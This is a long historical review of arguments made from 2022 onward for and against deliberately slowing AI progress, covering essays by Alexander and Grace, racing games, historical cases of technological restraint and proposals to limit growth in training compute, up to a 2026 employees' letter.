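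Kokotajlo also explained why he no longer opposed the idea. His median forecast for AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left less time to persuade the industry. He had also come to doubt his earlier assumption that a slowdown would become easier as AGI came closer because alarming demonstrations would alert people to the danger. He still wanted a well-coordinated group to make the attempt after long preparation, since one clumsy person acting alone could ruin the effort for everyone.

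Four years later he proposed a slowdown himself. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his team's Plan A would have nations use tradable limits on compute to cap growth at one doubling a year.

### Regulation and the history of restraint

In July a LessWrong member using the name of the agricultural scientist Norman Borlaug posted *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, which recommended deliberately overregulating AI development. Borlaug saw the existing strategy as placing a few alignment researchers in the top laboratories and hoping that they finished before their colleagues built AGI. Borlaug argued that every other strategy also needed time, and that almost nobody was working on ways to get more of it.

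When another member shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that regulation would mostly restrain the countries where safety-minded people had influence. If China then caught up, American politicians might respond by accelerating, which would undo the delay and could start a worse race. Within a country, responsible companies would probably comply first and lose ground to the others. The reader granted that a developer with a lead could slow down somewhat without losing it.

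A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, thought people were dismissing regulation too early. The commenter said these people assumed that no practical rule on software, hardware or data could hold everyone back, and that nobody had properly investigated that assumption. But Anderljung and Heim had started investigating the hardware part the year before.

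A year later, Borlaug described the original post as emotional and not very careful, and conceded that some of the reasons for thinking a slowdown impossible or undesirable had been good, though many looked foolish in hindsight. The revised proposal was to require that new systems pass a set of safety tests and be reasonably interpretable, so that people can understand how they reach their answers. If enough people came to accept the danger, Borlaug would add a hard cap on the compute used in training runs.

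In a 2022 essay, Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, examined whether history supports the claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology. He found a surprisingly varied record of delay and restraint, including with strategically promising technologies that people at the time considered obvious and almost inevitable. Nuclear weapons are a familiar case, since several countries that could have built them gave up trying. Sweden, for example, ran a serious weapons programme after the Second World War and abandoned it in the 1960s.

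Maas also argued that we probably underestimate how often people decide to stop developing a technology. An abandoned technology may leave behind only a few documents, rather than machines, factories and users, and historians can easily mistake a decision to stop for a technical failure. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that restraint always fails, but we still can't tell how often it succeeds, because any count would leave out the overlooked cases.

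He did not think the record transfers easily to AI, which lacks some of the features that have made bans possible elsewhere. One of his readers listed two factors in favor of restraint, that chip factories were becoming extremely expensive and that countries might keep discoveries secret for their own advantage. The same reader listed three against it, that computing power was already widespread, that China and the United States both considered AI important to their dominance, and that the public did not yet take the danger seriously. Sandberg's survey of bans also suggests that restraint would be difficult.

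### Alexander's essay of August 2022

On 8 August 2022, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published the essay that reached the widest audience. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released a recording of it the next day.

Alexander asks his readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" that includes both oil companies and environmental activists. Exxon works on fossil fuel capabilities and Greenpeace on fossil fuel safety. Everyone goes to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored with protesting and become a coal baron. He thought the AI safety community was similar. The people at DeepMind and OpenAI would probably answer that building AI and making it safe are complementary, just as one can build aeroplanes and also stop them from crashing. But many people in AI safety believed that nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligence and that the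 best hope was to delay it until somebody did, so to them working to advance AI looked like the opposite of the plan.

He then describes what opposition might involve, ruling out anything violent or illegal because it would lose all public support at once. He suggests that people could be less enthusiastic when a friend takes a job advancing AI, or campaign for regulation. Someone who did not trust governments to regulate wisely could still hope for rules burdensome enough to hamstring the industry. His examples of rules that effectively stopped an industry are the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power.

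Alexander's first argument against this was that other companies would take over. DeepMind and OpenAI at least employed safety researchers and listened to them, while the leaders of some competitors dismissed the concern. Opposition would also alienate the movement's allies inside the leading companies, who were best placed to use any alignment method that researchers found. He saw China as the biggest problem, because American regulations do not apply there and its government considers leadership in AI a matter of national security. He reduced the choice to three outcomes: OpenAI builds superintelligence in 2040, Facebook builds it in 2044, or China builds it in 2048.

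The dates in this example are only illustrative. Stopping OpenAI gains four years but replaces a more careful developer with a less careful one, and the argument depends on which matters more. If each extra year of research raises the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points, the exchange is worthwhile as long as Facebook's carelessness lowers that chance by less than 8 points. Alexander gave no such figures, and people who agree with his three outcomes can still disagree about which is best.

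The choice arises only because each rule in the example restrains only some developers. A limit that covered OpenAI, Facebook and Chinese companies equally would delay all three dates, so the order would stay roughly the same. Such a limit would require an agreement with China, which Alexander thought sounded really hard. When he said this to people who work on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

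Many readers nevertheless took the essay as a case against slowing AI. In September 2022 Alexander mentioned an interview in which Grace had responded to *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He doubted that she disagreed with him, since he had meant to survey opinions, not defend one side. In March 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, he asked people to stop citing him as an authority against a slowdown. He explained that every few weeks somebody would write an essay saying that we should slow AI, without specifics, and everyone would agree but nothing would happen. He had wanted to move the discussion past that stage.

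*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply on LessWrong, argues instead that the two sides mixed so easily because both believed that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI was the best tool for building it. Most environmentalists don't believe this about coal and oil, so they have less in common with Exxon. The reply compares AI safety researchers to the minority who accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner, such as by capturing carbon or preventing pipeline leaks. Anyone who doubts that AGI is needed to cure diseases or provide abundant energy has a simpler reason to delay it, since they would expect to lose less by waiting.

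Alexander later became less worried about China. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a critical response, summarises a later essay in which he argued that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China and that safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 per cent to training costs. Such rules would hardly affect the race, but a growth limit adopted by only one country would affect it far more. Suppose the tenfold advantage applied to the largest training runs, and a limit allowed American runs to double each year while Chinese runs grew fivefold. The lead would then shrink by a factor of 2.5 each year and disappear in about two and a half years.

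### Buying time

In November 2022 Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez argued on LessWrong that more people should work on delaying dangerous AI instead of doing technical alignment research. Their proposed methods included demonstrations of how AI systems go wrong, conversations with researchers and company leaders, and shared safety standards. Much of this resembled lc's proposal, but they left out the hostile comparison and treated the laboratories as partners.

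They argue that delaying AGI gives every alignment researcher more time. Suppose 300 people work on alignment. One more person working for ten years adds ten years of work. If that person instead delays AGI by 12 days, the 300 others gain 3,600 days between them, or about ten years. A modest contribution to delay could therefore be worth as much as a career in research, at least for someone who is not an exceptional researcher.

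The calculation assumes that time is useful to the people who receive it. If no one knows how to approach alignment, another 12 days may help very little. The calculation also treats the delay as certain, but a person who spends ten years talking to AI companies may achieve no delay, or may help them recruit. It also leaves out the hardware that could accumulate in the meantime.

People also disagreed about how to use the time a slowdown would provide. A commenter on a later essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, objected to its assumption that the main purpose of a slowdown was to let institutions improve. Most people the commenter had heard wanted time for technical research, which builds up steadily, whereas institutional progress can be lost. The purpose affects how long a delay has to be. A few extra months could help finish a research project, but would be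 too short to negotiate an inspection system like the nuclear ones, which took decades to develop.

### Compute in the debate

Compute played little part in most of these arguments. lc wanted to change researchers' minds, Borlaug argued in a July 2022 post for heavier regulation in general, and Alexander's argument depended on which company or country would develop advanced AI first. Maas asked whether restraint was possible for technologies of any kind.

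When lc and Yudkowsky did discuss computing power, they treated it as a reason for pessimism. lc told a commenter that if compute ever became the only thing holding AGI back, "we're doomed", because nobody could really control it. Yudkowsky thought the spread of graphics processors meant that a decision not to build AGI could not last. Heim and Anderljung had concluded nearly the opposite. Because chip making is concentrated, they thought governments would have more control if progress depended on huge numbers of advanced chips than if it depended on a clever insight.

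Both views can be right because they concern different quantities of compute. Ordinary graphics processors are too common for anyone to collect, as Yudkowsky thought. But a government can restrict the few suppliers of the top chips that a leading training run needs, as the United States did with its export controls in October 2022.

One of lc's readers made a suggestion close to the later proposals. The reader pointed out that terrorists do not have nuclear bombs because governments protect the materials and knowledge needed to make them, and suggested treating graphics processors the same way. Each person could own a certain number for private use, and companies could buy only up to a cap. A company at the cap could still do a larger training run by using its chips for longer.

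The cap that Borlaug suggested in 2023 applies to training runs and would fall over time to compensate for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below Chinchilla's training compute after five years. By then, Shavit's method would need about 243 times as many inspections, even if nobody had made any more chips. A growth limit of one doubling a year would be much easier to inspect, but it would let effective compute keep growing.

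Borlaug's cap also came several months after OpenAI's statement, so it cannot count as a forerunner. The posts of 2022 had made deliberately slowing AI a subject of open argument, but they had not yet connected it to the measurements of training compute or to the work on controlling chips.

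## Katja Grace's essay of December 2022 and its critics

On 22 December 2022 Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the fullest argument of that year for taking a slowdown seriously. Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project that looks for evidence about the future of AI, often in the history of other technologies. In a 2023 interview for Hear This Idea, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she mentioned studying how fast cotton gins improved, which might help show whether technologies tend to advance in jumps.

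Grace wrote that people who fear AI could kill everyone should start from "a strong 'probably'" when they ask whether to try slowing it, and should think for a while before dismissing every way of doing so. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try a particular measure. She was unsure about near-term attempts in general, but tentatively favored them.

Grace felt more strongly that people in AI safety were applying a double standard. For about fifteen years they had been trying to work out how to build a superintelligence that would be good for humanity, despite the enormous difficulties. But when someone suggested slowing AI down, they dropped the subject because coordinating many people would be difficult. She saw no good evidence that slowing AI is much harder than aligning it. Her argument is a good reason to investigate a slowdown, but it doesn't show that one would work, since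 both tasks may be too hard.

### What she counted as slowing AI

Grace included three things:

- AI progress in general becomes slower, for example because funding falls.
- Researchers and funders move from more dangerous work to other work, for example away from very large models.
- Developers halt certain kinds of work until they can be confident that it is safe, which could mean forever if a system is inherently unsafe.

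The second is a form of differential technological development. A growth limit fits mainly under the first, though it would act on training compute instead of funding.

She then listed about ten kinds of action, most of which need no treaty. People can decline to work on AI or fund it, and try to persuade others to do the same. They can also pay or publicly criticize those they fail to persuade. Researchers can agree in advance on precautions for particular situations. AI companies can publish less of what helps their competitors. A journal could confirm that a result exists and record who found it first, without revealing the details. The physicist Leo Szilard and others had arranged something similar in the 1940s to stop nuclear research from helping Germany.

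One suggestion on Grace's list is to reduce the amount of compute available for AI through rules on production and trade, the choices of chip sellers, or buying up chips. She did not develop the idea or discuss limiting the size or growth of training runs.

### Technologies that people have held back

Many people told Grace that nobody can hold back a useful technology. She first replied that a technology's usefulness depends on what it does to its owner. Nobody builds machines to spread caviar on roads, and an AI that would probably kill its makers is worth even less to them. They might still build it by mistake, but they have no economic incentive to. This argument can persuade only people who already expect disaster, so she also needed examples of valuable technologies that people had held back.

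Grace listed about ten technologies that she guessed were developing much more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. AI Impacts later examined some of them. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger had investigated and, separately, a longer set of plausible cases that nobody there had investigated.

#### Strep A vaccines

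According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. If so, one cautious regulator held up important medical research for decades. But we don't know how many of those deaths, if any, the ban caused, because trials might not have produced a vaccine that worked. An American ban also doesn't explain why no other country developed one. Strep A is on neither of the two lists, so this example needs more checking before anyone relies on it.

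#### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best documented of these examples. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises Heninger's findings that Italy banned nuclear power and that American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Korzekwa says that such restrictions sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and cause thousands of deaths a year. The list on AI Impacts' site gives a lower range of $1 billion to $10 billion.

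The restrictions also slowed the technology. At first, each doubling of total nuclear capacity reduced construction costs by a constant fraction, as has happened with solar power. Around 1970 costs began to rise, steeply in the United States and more gradually in France. Companies built fewer plants and ran fewer small experiments, so engineers had less chance to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely.

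A leading AI training run, like a nuclear plant, needs a large, expensive facility, and Korzekwa expects the lessons from nuclear power to apply better if this remains true of powerful AI. He also gives two reasons for caution. Officials can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data centre training an AI system may look just like one updating a search engine. Also, two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world, so restraint as successful as that on nuclear power might not be enough.

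A reader of Grace's essay on LessWrong pointed out that governments had held back nuclear power stations much more than nuclear weapons. If they treated AI the same way, we would lose many of its benefits and still have the most dangerous military systems.

#### Human genetic modification

Grace considered the genetic modification of humans a notable example of restraint because, as far as she knew, countries barely pursued it even though it would make them more competitive, and they had not explicitly coordinated to hold back. China imprisoned the Chinese scientist He Jiankui after he edited the genes of embryos that were later born as babies.

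AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case that it has not investigated. Governments probably face little temptation here, because children take about twenty years to grow up and any economic benefit would come much later than it does with AI. A reader of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* raised the same objection to the nuclear comparison. A company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later, so regulators will find it harder to win political support.

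#### Who would have profited

Korzekwa thought the main reason to doubt these cases was that it is unclear who could have profited. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly, so Pfizer and Moderna would not necessarily have earned much more. They therefore had less reason to run the trials than society as a whole did. Korzekwa expected AI companies to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could.

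Some of the restraint was also fragile. Scientists long avoided research on geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate to counter global warming. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. A taboo would be harder to establish in AI, where many people already have careers.

The examples refute the claim that people always develop valuable technologies as fast as they can. They are much weaker evidence that governments could restrain companies that expect large profits soon. But a limit on the largest training runs has the advantage of targeting innovation. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that regulators can prevent innovation more easily than they can stop the spread of an existing technology, because innovation needs capital, educated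 workers, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, whereas copying is much easier.

### Three games about racing

Another common objection to slowing down is that AI is an arms race, so whoever holds back loses. Grace examined this with three simple games. In each, two players decide whether to build. A player who builds gives up 1 unit, and each player has 10 units to lose.

In the first game, an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In the second, which Grace calls the suicide race, both players lose their 10 units if anyone builds. In the third, if anyone builds, the result is disaster half the time and the arms race otherwise. The table gives one player's average payoff. The last column, calculated for this report, extends the third game to any chance of disaster p.

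| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of disaster | Chance of disaster p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player | 9 | −11 | −1 | 9 − 20p |
| Only the other player | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both players | −1 | −11 | −6 | −1 − 10p |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the other player does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. In the suicide race, building is always worse, so neither player has a reason to build even if the other plans to. In the third game, each player does best by copying the other. If the other holds back, a player gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building. If the other builds, a player gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back.

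Grace noted that the right choice depends on the chance of disaster but did not calculate where it changes. The thresholds follow from the last column:

- If the other player holds back, building pays when 9 − 20p > 0, so when p is below 45 per cent.
- If the other player builds, building pays when −1 − 10p > −10, so when p is below 90 per cent.

Whatever the other player does, building is therefore the better choice below 45 per cent and the worse choice above 90 per cent. Between those figures, building is better only if the other player also builds.

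Trust matters most in that middle range. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, a player should hold back only if it thinks the other is less than 20 per cent likely to build. If the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, it can hold back even if it thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to build. Near the lower threshold, therefore, a little suspicion is enough to start a race, and inspections that reduce suspicion could prevent one.

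Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in a survey gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Under her payoffs, that risk is well within the range that produces an arms race. But she assigns extinction and losing to a rival the same loss of 10 units, and she says that the numbers are made up. If extinction is instead a loss of E units, the lower threshold becomes 9/(10 + E). For a player who considers extinction ten times as bad as losing to a rival, E is 100 and the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, so at a 10 per cent risk that player should hold back if its rival does.

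The upper threshold stays at 90 per cent no matter how bad extinction is. In this game, two builders create no more danger than one, so a player whose rival is building cannot reduce the danger by holding back. If a second builder added to the danger, holding back would make sense at lower levels of risk.

Several LessWrong readers objected that real developers make a long series of small improvements rather than a single choice. Most of these improvements produce something useful and harmless, and nobody knows which one will be dangerous. Even if 99 laboratories stop in time, one that underestimates the risk can go ahead. Another reader suggested that AI begins as an arms race and becomes a suicide race at some unknown level of capability. Under a growth limit, the players could agree to approach that level more slowly without agreeing on where it is.

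### A fuller model of safety and speed

Grace also shared a spreadsheet that models two developers, Alice and Bob, in more detail. Each divides their effort between safety and capabilities, and the more effort Alice puts into capabilities compared with Bob, the more likely she is to finish first. Each developer's total safety is their own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. The winner's AI may or may not be aligned, and either case can lead to various futures, including lock-in, where somebody uses powerful technology to fix a particular set of values permanently.

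In the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013, a team's caution helps only if that team wins. In Grace's model, the loser's safety research can also make the winner's AI safer.

In one of her examples, racing looks like the obvious choice for Alice:

- An unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in something mediocre.
- Bob spends everything on capabilities. If Alice does the same, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If she spends everything on safety, Bob is certain to win.
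- Bob benefits from half of Alice's safety work.
- Bob has a 5 per cent chance of wasting an aligned AI on a mediocre or slightly bad future, whereas Alice would always use it well.

In the model, Alice should still put everything into safety, as a rough calculation shows. It values utopia at 1, extinction at 0, a mediocre future at 0.05 and a slightly bad one at −0.05. It assumes that half of full safety gives an even chance of alignment, and that an unaligned AI leads to utopia if it causes neither doom nor lock-in.

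If Alice races, half the time she wins with an unaligned AI, which is worth 0.86 + 0.07 × 0.05, or about 0.864. If she works on safety, half the time Bob wins with an aligned AI, which is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.948. Under either plan, Bob wins with an unaligned AI the other half of the time. Safety work is therefore better by half the difference between the two values, or about 0.04.

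This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If Bob had more than a 13 per cent chance of wasting an aligned AI, Alice should race. If he ignored her safety research, she would gain nothing by doing it instead of racing. The model also has only two developers, who cannot make an agreement or monitor each other.

Grace thought her models probably weren't very good. She claimed only that whether to go faster or slower depends on many uncertain numbers, so racing is not obviously right. Given the same uncertainty, racing could still be right. She also pointed out that real players can talk to each other. If the United States would accept limits but fears that China would not, China is in a good position to propose a mutual slowdown.

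### What a few years could bring

Grace accepted that huge efforts might delay dangerous AI by only a couple of years. She thought people who dismissed such a delay were making a common mistake in discussions of AI risk, treating every force as either zero or unlimited. On that assumption, a temporary delay seems worthless, and so does a rule that will not stop every dangerous project.

Grace gave several reasons why delaying AI by a couple of years might matter. Safety research and policy work would continue, and each year of delay would give the rest of humanity eight billion person-years, only a tiny part of which would have to be useful. Relations between countries change often, so an agreement that is impossible now may become possible. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did about covid in February 2020, and a delay of one year might lead people to demand a longer one. She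 suspected the delay could be much longer, because rules and public distaste have often held technologies back for more than a year or two.

A growth limit could produce a delay about as long as Grace had in mind. In the earlier example with threefold algorithmic progress, the delay was a year and a half.

Public opinion can help only if people find the danger convincing. Grace could not remember having trouble discussing it with strangers, some of whom, including a driver and a make-up artist, were already worried. She guessed that persuading about ten leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. One LessWrong reader replied that policymakers and most AI experts found the danger too speculative to outweigh the benefits of rapid progress, and that most AI companies spent almost nothing on reducing it.

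Other readers pointed out that even after the pandemic, governments still funded research that makes viruses more dangerous, which seemed a bad sign for AI. Someone answered that the United States had already imposed enormously disruptive chip controls on China, and had done nothing comparable about viruses. The controls show that a government will intervene forcefully in AI, but the United States imposed them to hold back a rival, which is much easier to win support for than holding back its own companies.

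The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman later noted that the calls to slow AI had little economic analysis behind them, even though introducing AI more slowly might leave more time to find dangers and write suitable rules.

### Overhangs and careful developers

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had two main reasons to doubt the value of an active slowdown, even if it were feasible. The first was the hardware overhang, along with a similar build-up of better algorithms. He argued that if hardware and algorithms keep improving while developers hold back, a dangerous AI that appears later will be able to take over more easily.

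His second reason was that a slowdown would probably restrict careful developers most. If public pressure led to compute restrictions on companies that say they are building AGI, the restrictions would fall on companies that have safety teams. Another company could escape them by dismissing the danger and describing its equally powerful systems as mere tools.

Legislators could avoid this problem by basing the rule on training compute, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is the same size whatever the company calls the result. Shah's objection would still apply to voluntary restraint and to rules in a single country.

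He also had a personal reason. He thought he could do more good with his limited time and resources by working on alignment. That doesn't rule out other people working on a slowdown. Grace complained that writers often ask what "we" should do when they mean the AI safety community, although many people outside it also have a stake in the outcome. If campaigning would damage that community's friendships with AI companies, someone outside it could campaign instead.

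She also rejected the idea that campaigning would betray those friends. Many AI researchers agree that the danger is serious, and presumably none wants to destroy the world. She accepted that the researchers might react badly, but thought people should call this a risk of punishment, not disloyalty by those who ask for caution.

### Allies with other reasons to oppose AI

In December 2022 digital artists were protesting against AI-generated pictures, and some reportedly planned to hire a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright rules. Four days after Grace's essay, Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, warned people worried about extinction against supporting such campaigns just because they might slow AI. He sympathised with many of Grace's arguments but disagreed that any delay would be acceptable.

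Grace had argued that people can obstruct something without understanding it well. She said badly informed regulators slow things down every day without meaning to, so she expected even poorly aimed rules to slow AI on balance. Matthew Barnett replied that AI development depends on compute, data and algorithms, and that the kind of AI we get depends on which of these a rule restricts. For example, he said, if copyright law allowed developers to train only on works in the public domain, a model might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago. Alignment researchers could also lose access to data they need.

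He was especially worried that bad rules would be hard to replace. If powerful AI was more than five years away, he expected better chances to pass regulation openly justified by the danger of extinction. If it was closer, he thought working with these groups might be desperate but sensible.

A limit on the growth of training compute would not restrict data or algorithms. One reader of Grace's essay guessed, with little confidence, that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would turn from scaling to better algorithms. For that to happen in the earlier example, methods would have to improve more than sixfold a year instead of threefold.

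A former organiser of climate protests told Barnett to ask the artists before assuming they would reject a better policy. The organiser argued that opposition to AI would grow anyway, so it was better to bring artists good proposals early than to leave them to campaign for bad ones. This would work only if the proposals served some of the artists' aims. A limit on the largest training runs, for example, would do little for an illustrator whose customers already use a much smaller model.

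A later reviewer on LessWrong thought Grace's essay had probably been very influential, because many people adopted slowing AI as a goal around that time. But the reviewer also thought the campaigns that followed relied too much on rhetoric, and argued that complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation would count against a great many technologies, most of which have made people better off. Another reviewer thought the essay had helped to change the prevailing view. Both were close to the debate and were giving their impressions, and neither tried to separate the essay's effect from that of other events at the time.

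### Restraint and slowing

Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, commented on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post sharing the essay, the day after publication. He agreed with many of the essay's points but thought it put very different things under one name. He would define slowing AI as reducing how fast AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone releases the systems. Reducing investment in compute could meet that definition, but sharing good safety practices or releasing systems more carefully might not. He added that many of Grace's arguments defended AI policy in general, and that much of what she listed was already happening.

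Another forum member asked whether restraint would slow AI anyway, since companies that release less earn less money for research. Brundage thought the link between revenue from releases and AI progress was weak. He argued that chips had become cheaper mainly because of general progress in the industry and spending on video games, and that Google valued DeepMind for its less advanced work and as a long-term investment. He added that companies could make their releases safer without stopping them, but mostly lacked good ideas and people to carry them out.

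The link has since become stronger, as he warned it could. Data centres now bring in most of Nvidia's revenue, and the leading AI companies depend on sales and on investors who expect sales. AI has therefore become more like nuclear power, where building fewer plants slowed the technology's development. Holding back releases would probably slow AI more today than in 2022, though nobody has measured by how much.

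In her 2023 interview, Grace said she had been thinking about the difference between slowing the start of training runs and slowing releases. A growth limit slows the start of training runs, so it would count as slowing under Brundage's definition. It would also restrict systems that a company never releases, which matters if the danger begins inside the company.

### When extra time is most valuable

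In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, who also worked at AI Impacts, listed about twenty factors that a plan to slow AI could affect. They include how many companies are close to the lead, how worried developers are, how well they can coordinate, and whether the more careful ones fall behind. Two plans that delay AI by the same amount can differ on all of these. He also listed some drawbacks of delay, such as more time for people to misuse existing AI and for other technologies to cause harm.

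He argued that time becomes more valuable as AI approaches the dangerous level, because researchers can then study powerful models directly, people know better what needs doing, and developers can spend longer making a particular model safe. Grace had mentioned a related argument against acting early. If people can slow AI only by a certain amount, perhaps because a leading company has a limited lead to give up, it might be better to save that slowing for later. One of her readers wanted to describe the goal as preparing to slow down when extra time is most needed.

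Some early measures could even shorten the final period, because companies that spend less on compute now may later be able to increase their spending much faster. Stein-Perlman estimated in April 2023 that the final training run of a large language model cost about $40 million, while the big technology companies were worth around $1 trillion. He expected spending to rise, which would leave less room for a sudden jump, whereas a limit on training compute would preserve that room.

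Suppose the most valuable time is the final period, when effective compute grows by the last factor of ten before the dangerous level. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year without a limit and sixfold with one, so this period would last about 11 months without the limit and 15 months with it. Without algorithmic progress, those figures would be 20 and 40 months.

Developers would get the extra months only if the limit were still in force at that point. If governments lifted it shortly before the dangerous level, companies with enough money and chips could make the sudden jump described earlier. The last factor of ten might then pass faster than if there had never been a limit.

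## How these ideas reached proposals to limit compute growth, 2023 to 2026

Before 2023, several writers came close to proposing a growth limit, but none suggested limiting the growth of the largest training run to a fixed factor each year. Gwern wanted to slow the rate at which chips improve, and Berglas wanted chips to stop getting faster. One of lc's readers suggested a cap on how many graphics processors a company could buy, and Grace's list of options included reducing the compute available for AI.

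The idea of limiting compute growth was easy to think of after 2018. Amodei and Hernandez had drawn the growth of training compute as a line on a graph, and a growth limit would be a line with a gentler slope. OpenAI's statement is an early explicit proposal but may not be the first, since someone may have suggested a limit earlier in a forum comment, a talk or a private memo.

### OpenAI's sentence of February 2023

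On 24 February 2023, OpenAI published a statement in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the leading developers may eventually need to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

Altman gave no rate, starting point or way to check compliance. In the same paragraph, he called for independent audits before release and public standards for when to stop a training run. He also wanted major governments to have insight into runs above a certain scale, but the developers would agree on the limit on compute growth among themselves.

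He did not explain why he suggested limiting growth instead of size, but the rest of the statement suggests a reason. Altman thought stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable, and he wanted a gradual transition in which people get used to each system before a more powerful one arrives. A limit on growth would fit that aim because it spreads growth over time, while a cap on size eventually ends it.

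Two older ideas appear in the footnotes of *Sam Altman: Planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy on the Alignment Forum. Altman expected AGI to need so much compute that the world would know who was working on it. Anderljung and Carlier had made a similar point about detecting large amounts of hardware. Altman also used the overhang argument, writing that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because less unused compute would have accumulated by then. He did not say where either idea came from.

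The overhang argument is hard to reconcile with a limit on the growth of training compute, because the limit could itself add to the stock of unused chips. Altman may have had a late and temporary limit in mind, since he also thought developers would need to coordinate a slowdown "at critical junctures".

### People who link the earlier research to OpenAI

Altman thanked ten people for reviewing drafts of the statement. Three of them, Jack Clark, Helen Toner and Allan Dafoe, co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report that recommended detailed accounts of compute. Toner sat on OpenAI's board and worked at CSET, which had published the studies of the chip supply chain. Dafoe had founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung worked. People who knew the earlier research therefore read the statement before publication, but the acknowledgements do not show what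 each contributed.

Another reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*. It shows passages from the draft alongside his remarks and the final wording, with some text redacted at Altman's request. He does not reproduce the sentence about compute, so its origin remains unknown.

The sentence plausibly came from people at OpenAI who knew the earlier debate, but the evidence is circumstantial. Brundage, who led the 2020 report, worked there. In December 2022, nine weeks before the statement, he wrote in response to Grace's essay that reducing investment in compute could count as slowing AI. Kokotajlo, who had discussed slowdowns on LessWrong that April, had also joined the company. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later suspected that a few OpenAI employees, mainly on the safety team, had inspired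 much of the statement.

OpenAI knew the research on measuring compute, because it had published the 2018 analysis itself. Its leaders first used the results to forecast AI progress. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* reports that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, cited the trend to argue that AGI might be near. It also gives a more pessimistic reading, which is that anyone who had underestimated how fast compute was growing had overestimated how much progress each increase in compute produced.

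By 2023, several of the researchers behind these measurements, including Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, had left to help found a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Khan had moved from CSET to the White House National Security Council, which connects his research to American chip policy but not to a growth limit. Shavit joined OpenAI later in 2023, after publishing his paper on verification.

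### The pause letter

The most direct link from OpenAI's sentence to a later proposal is its quotation in the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, published in March 2023. The signatories agreed with Altman's sentence, which was about independent review and compute growth, and said that the time had come to act on it.

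But they called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which is closer to a temporary level cap than to a growth limit. They used OpenAI's sentence to show that a leading developer had already accepted the principle of restraint.

The letter's notes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among works on the risks of AI, so its debt to earlier research on those risks is also documented. The citation does not show that Bostrom's discussion of hardware influenced the letter, and the call for a pause did not depend on that discussion.

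OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a competing explanation for the timing. It brought AI to public attention and put pressure on other companies to release their own systems. One reader of the Alignment Forum copy of Altman's statement thought the release had massively accelerated the race and made coordination harder. The reader also suspected that the case for reaching AGI soon was an after-the-fact justification for what Altman already wanted to do. A developer in a faster race has more reason to want a limit that also binds its rivals, whether or not anyone there has read research on compute governance.

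### The employees' letter of July 2026

More than three years later, employees of the leading AI companies made their own appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reports that it appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,324 signatures. The signers included Amodei, who had helped measure the growth of compute in 2018; Clark, who had reviewed OpenAI's statement in 2023; and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

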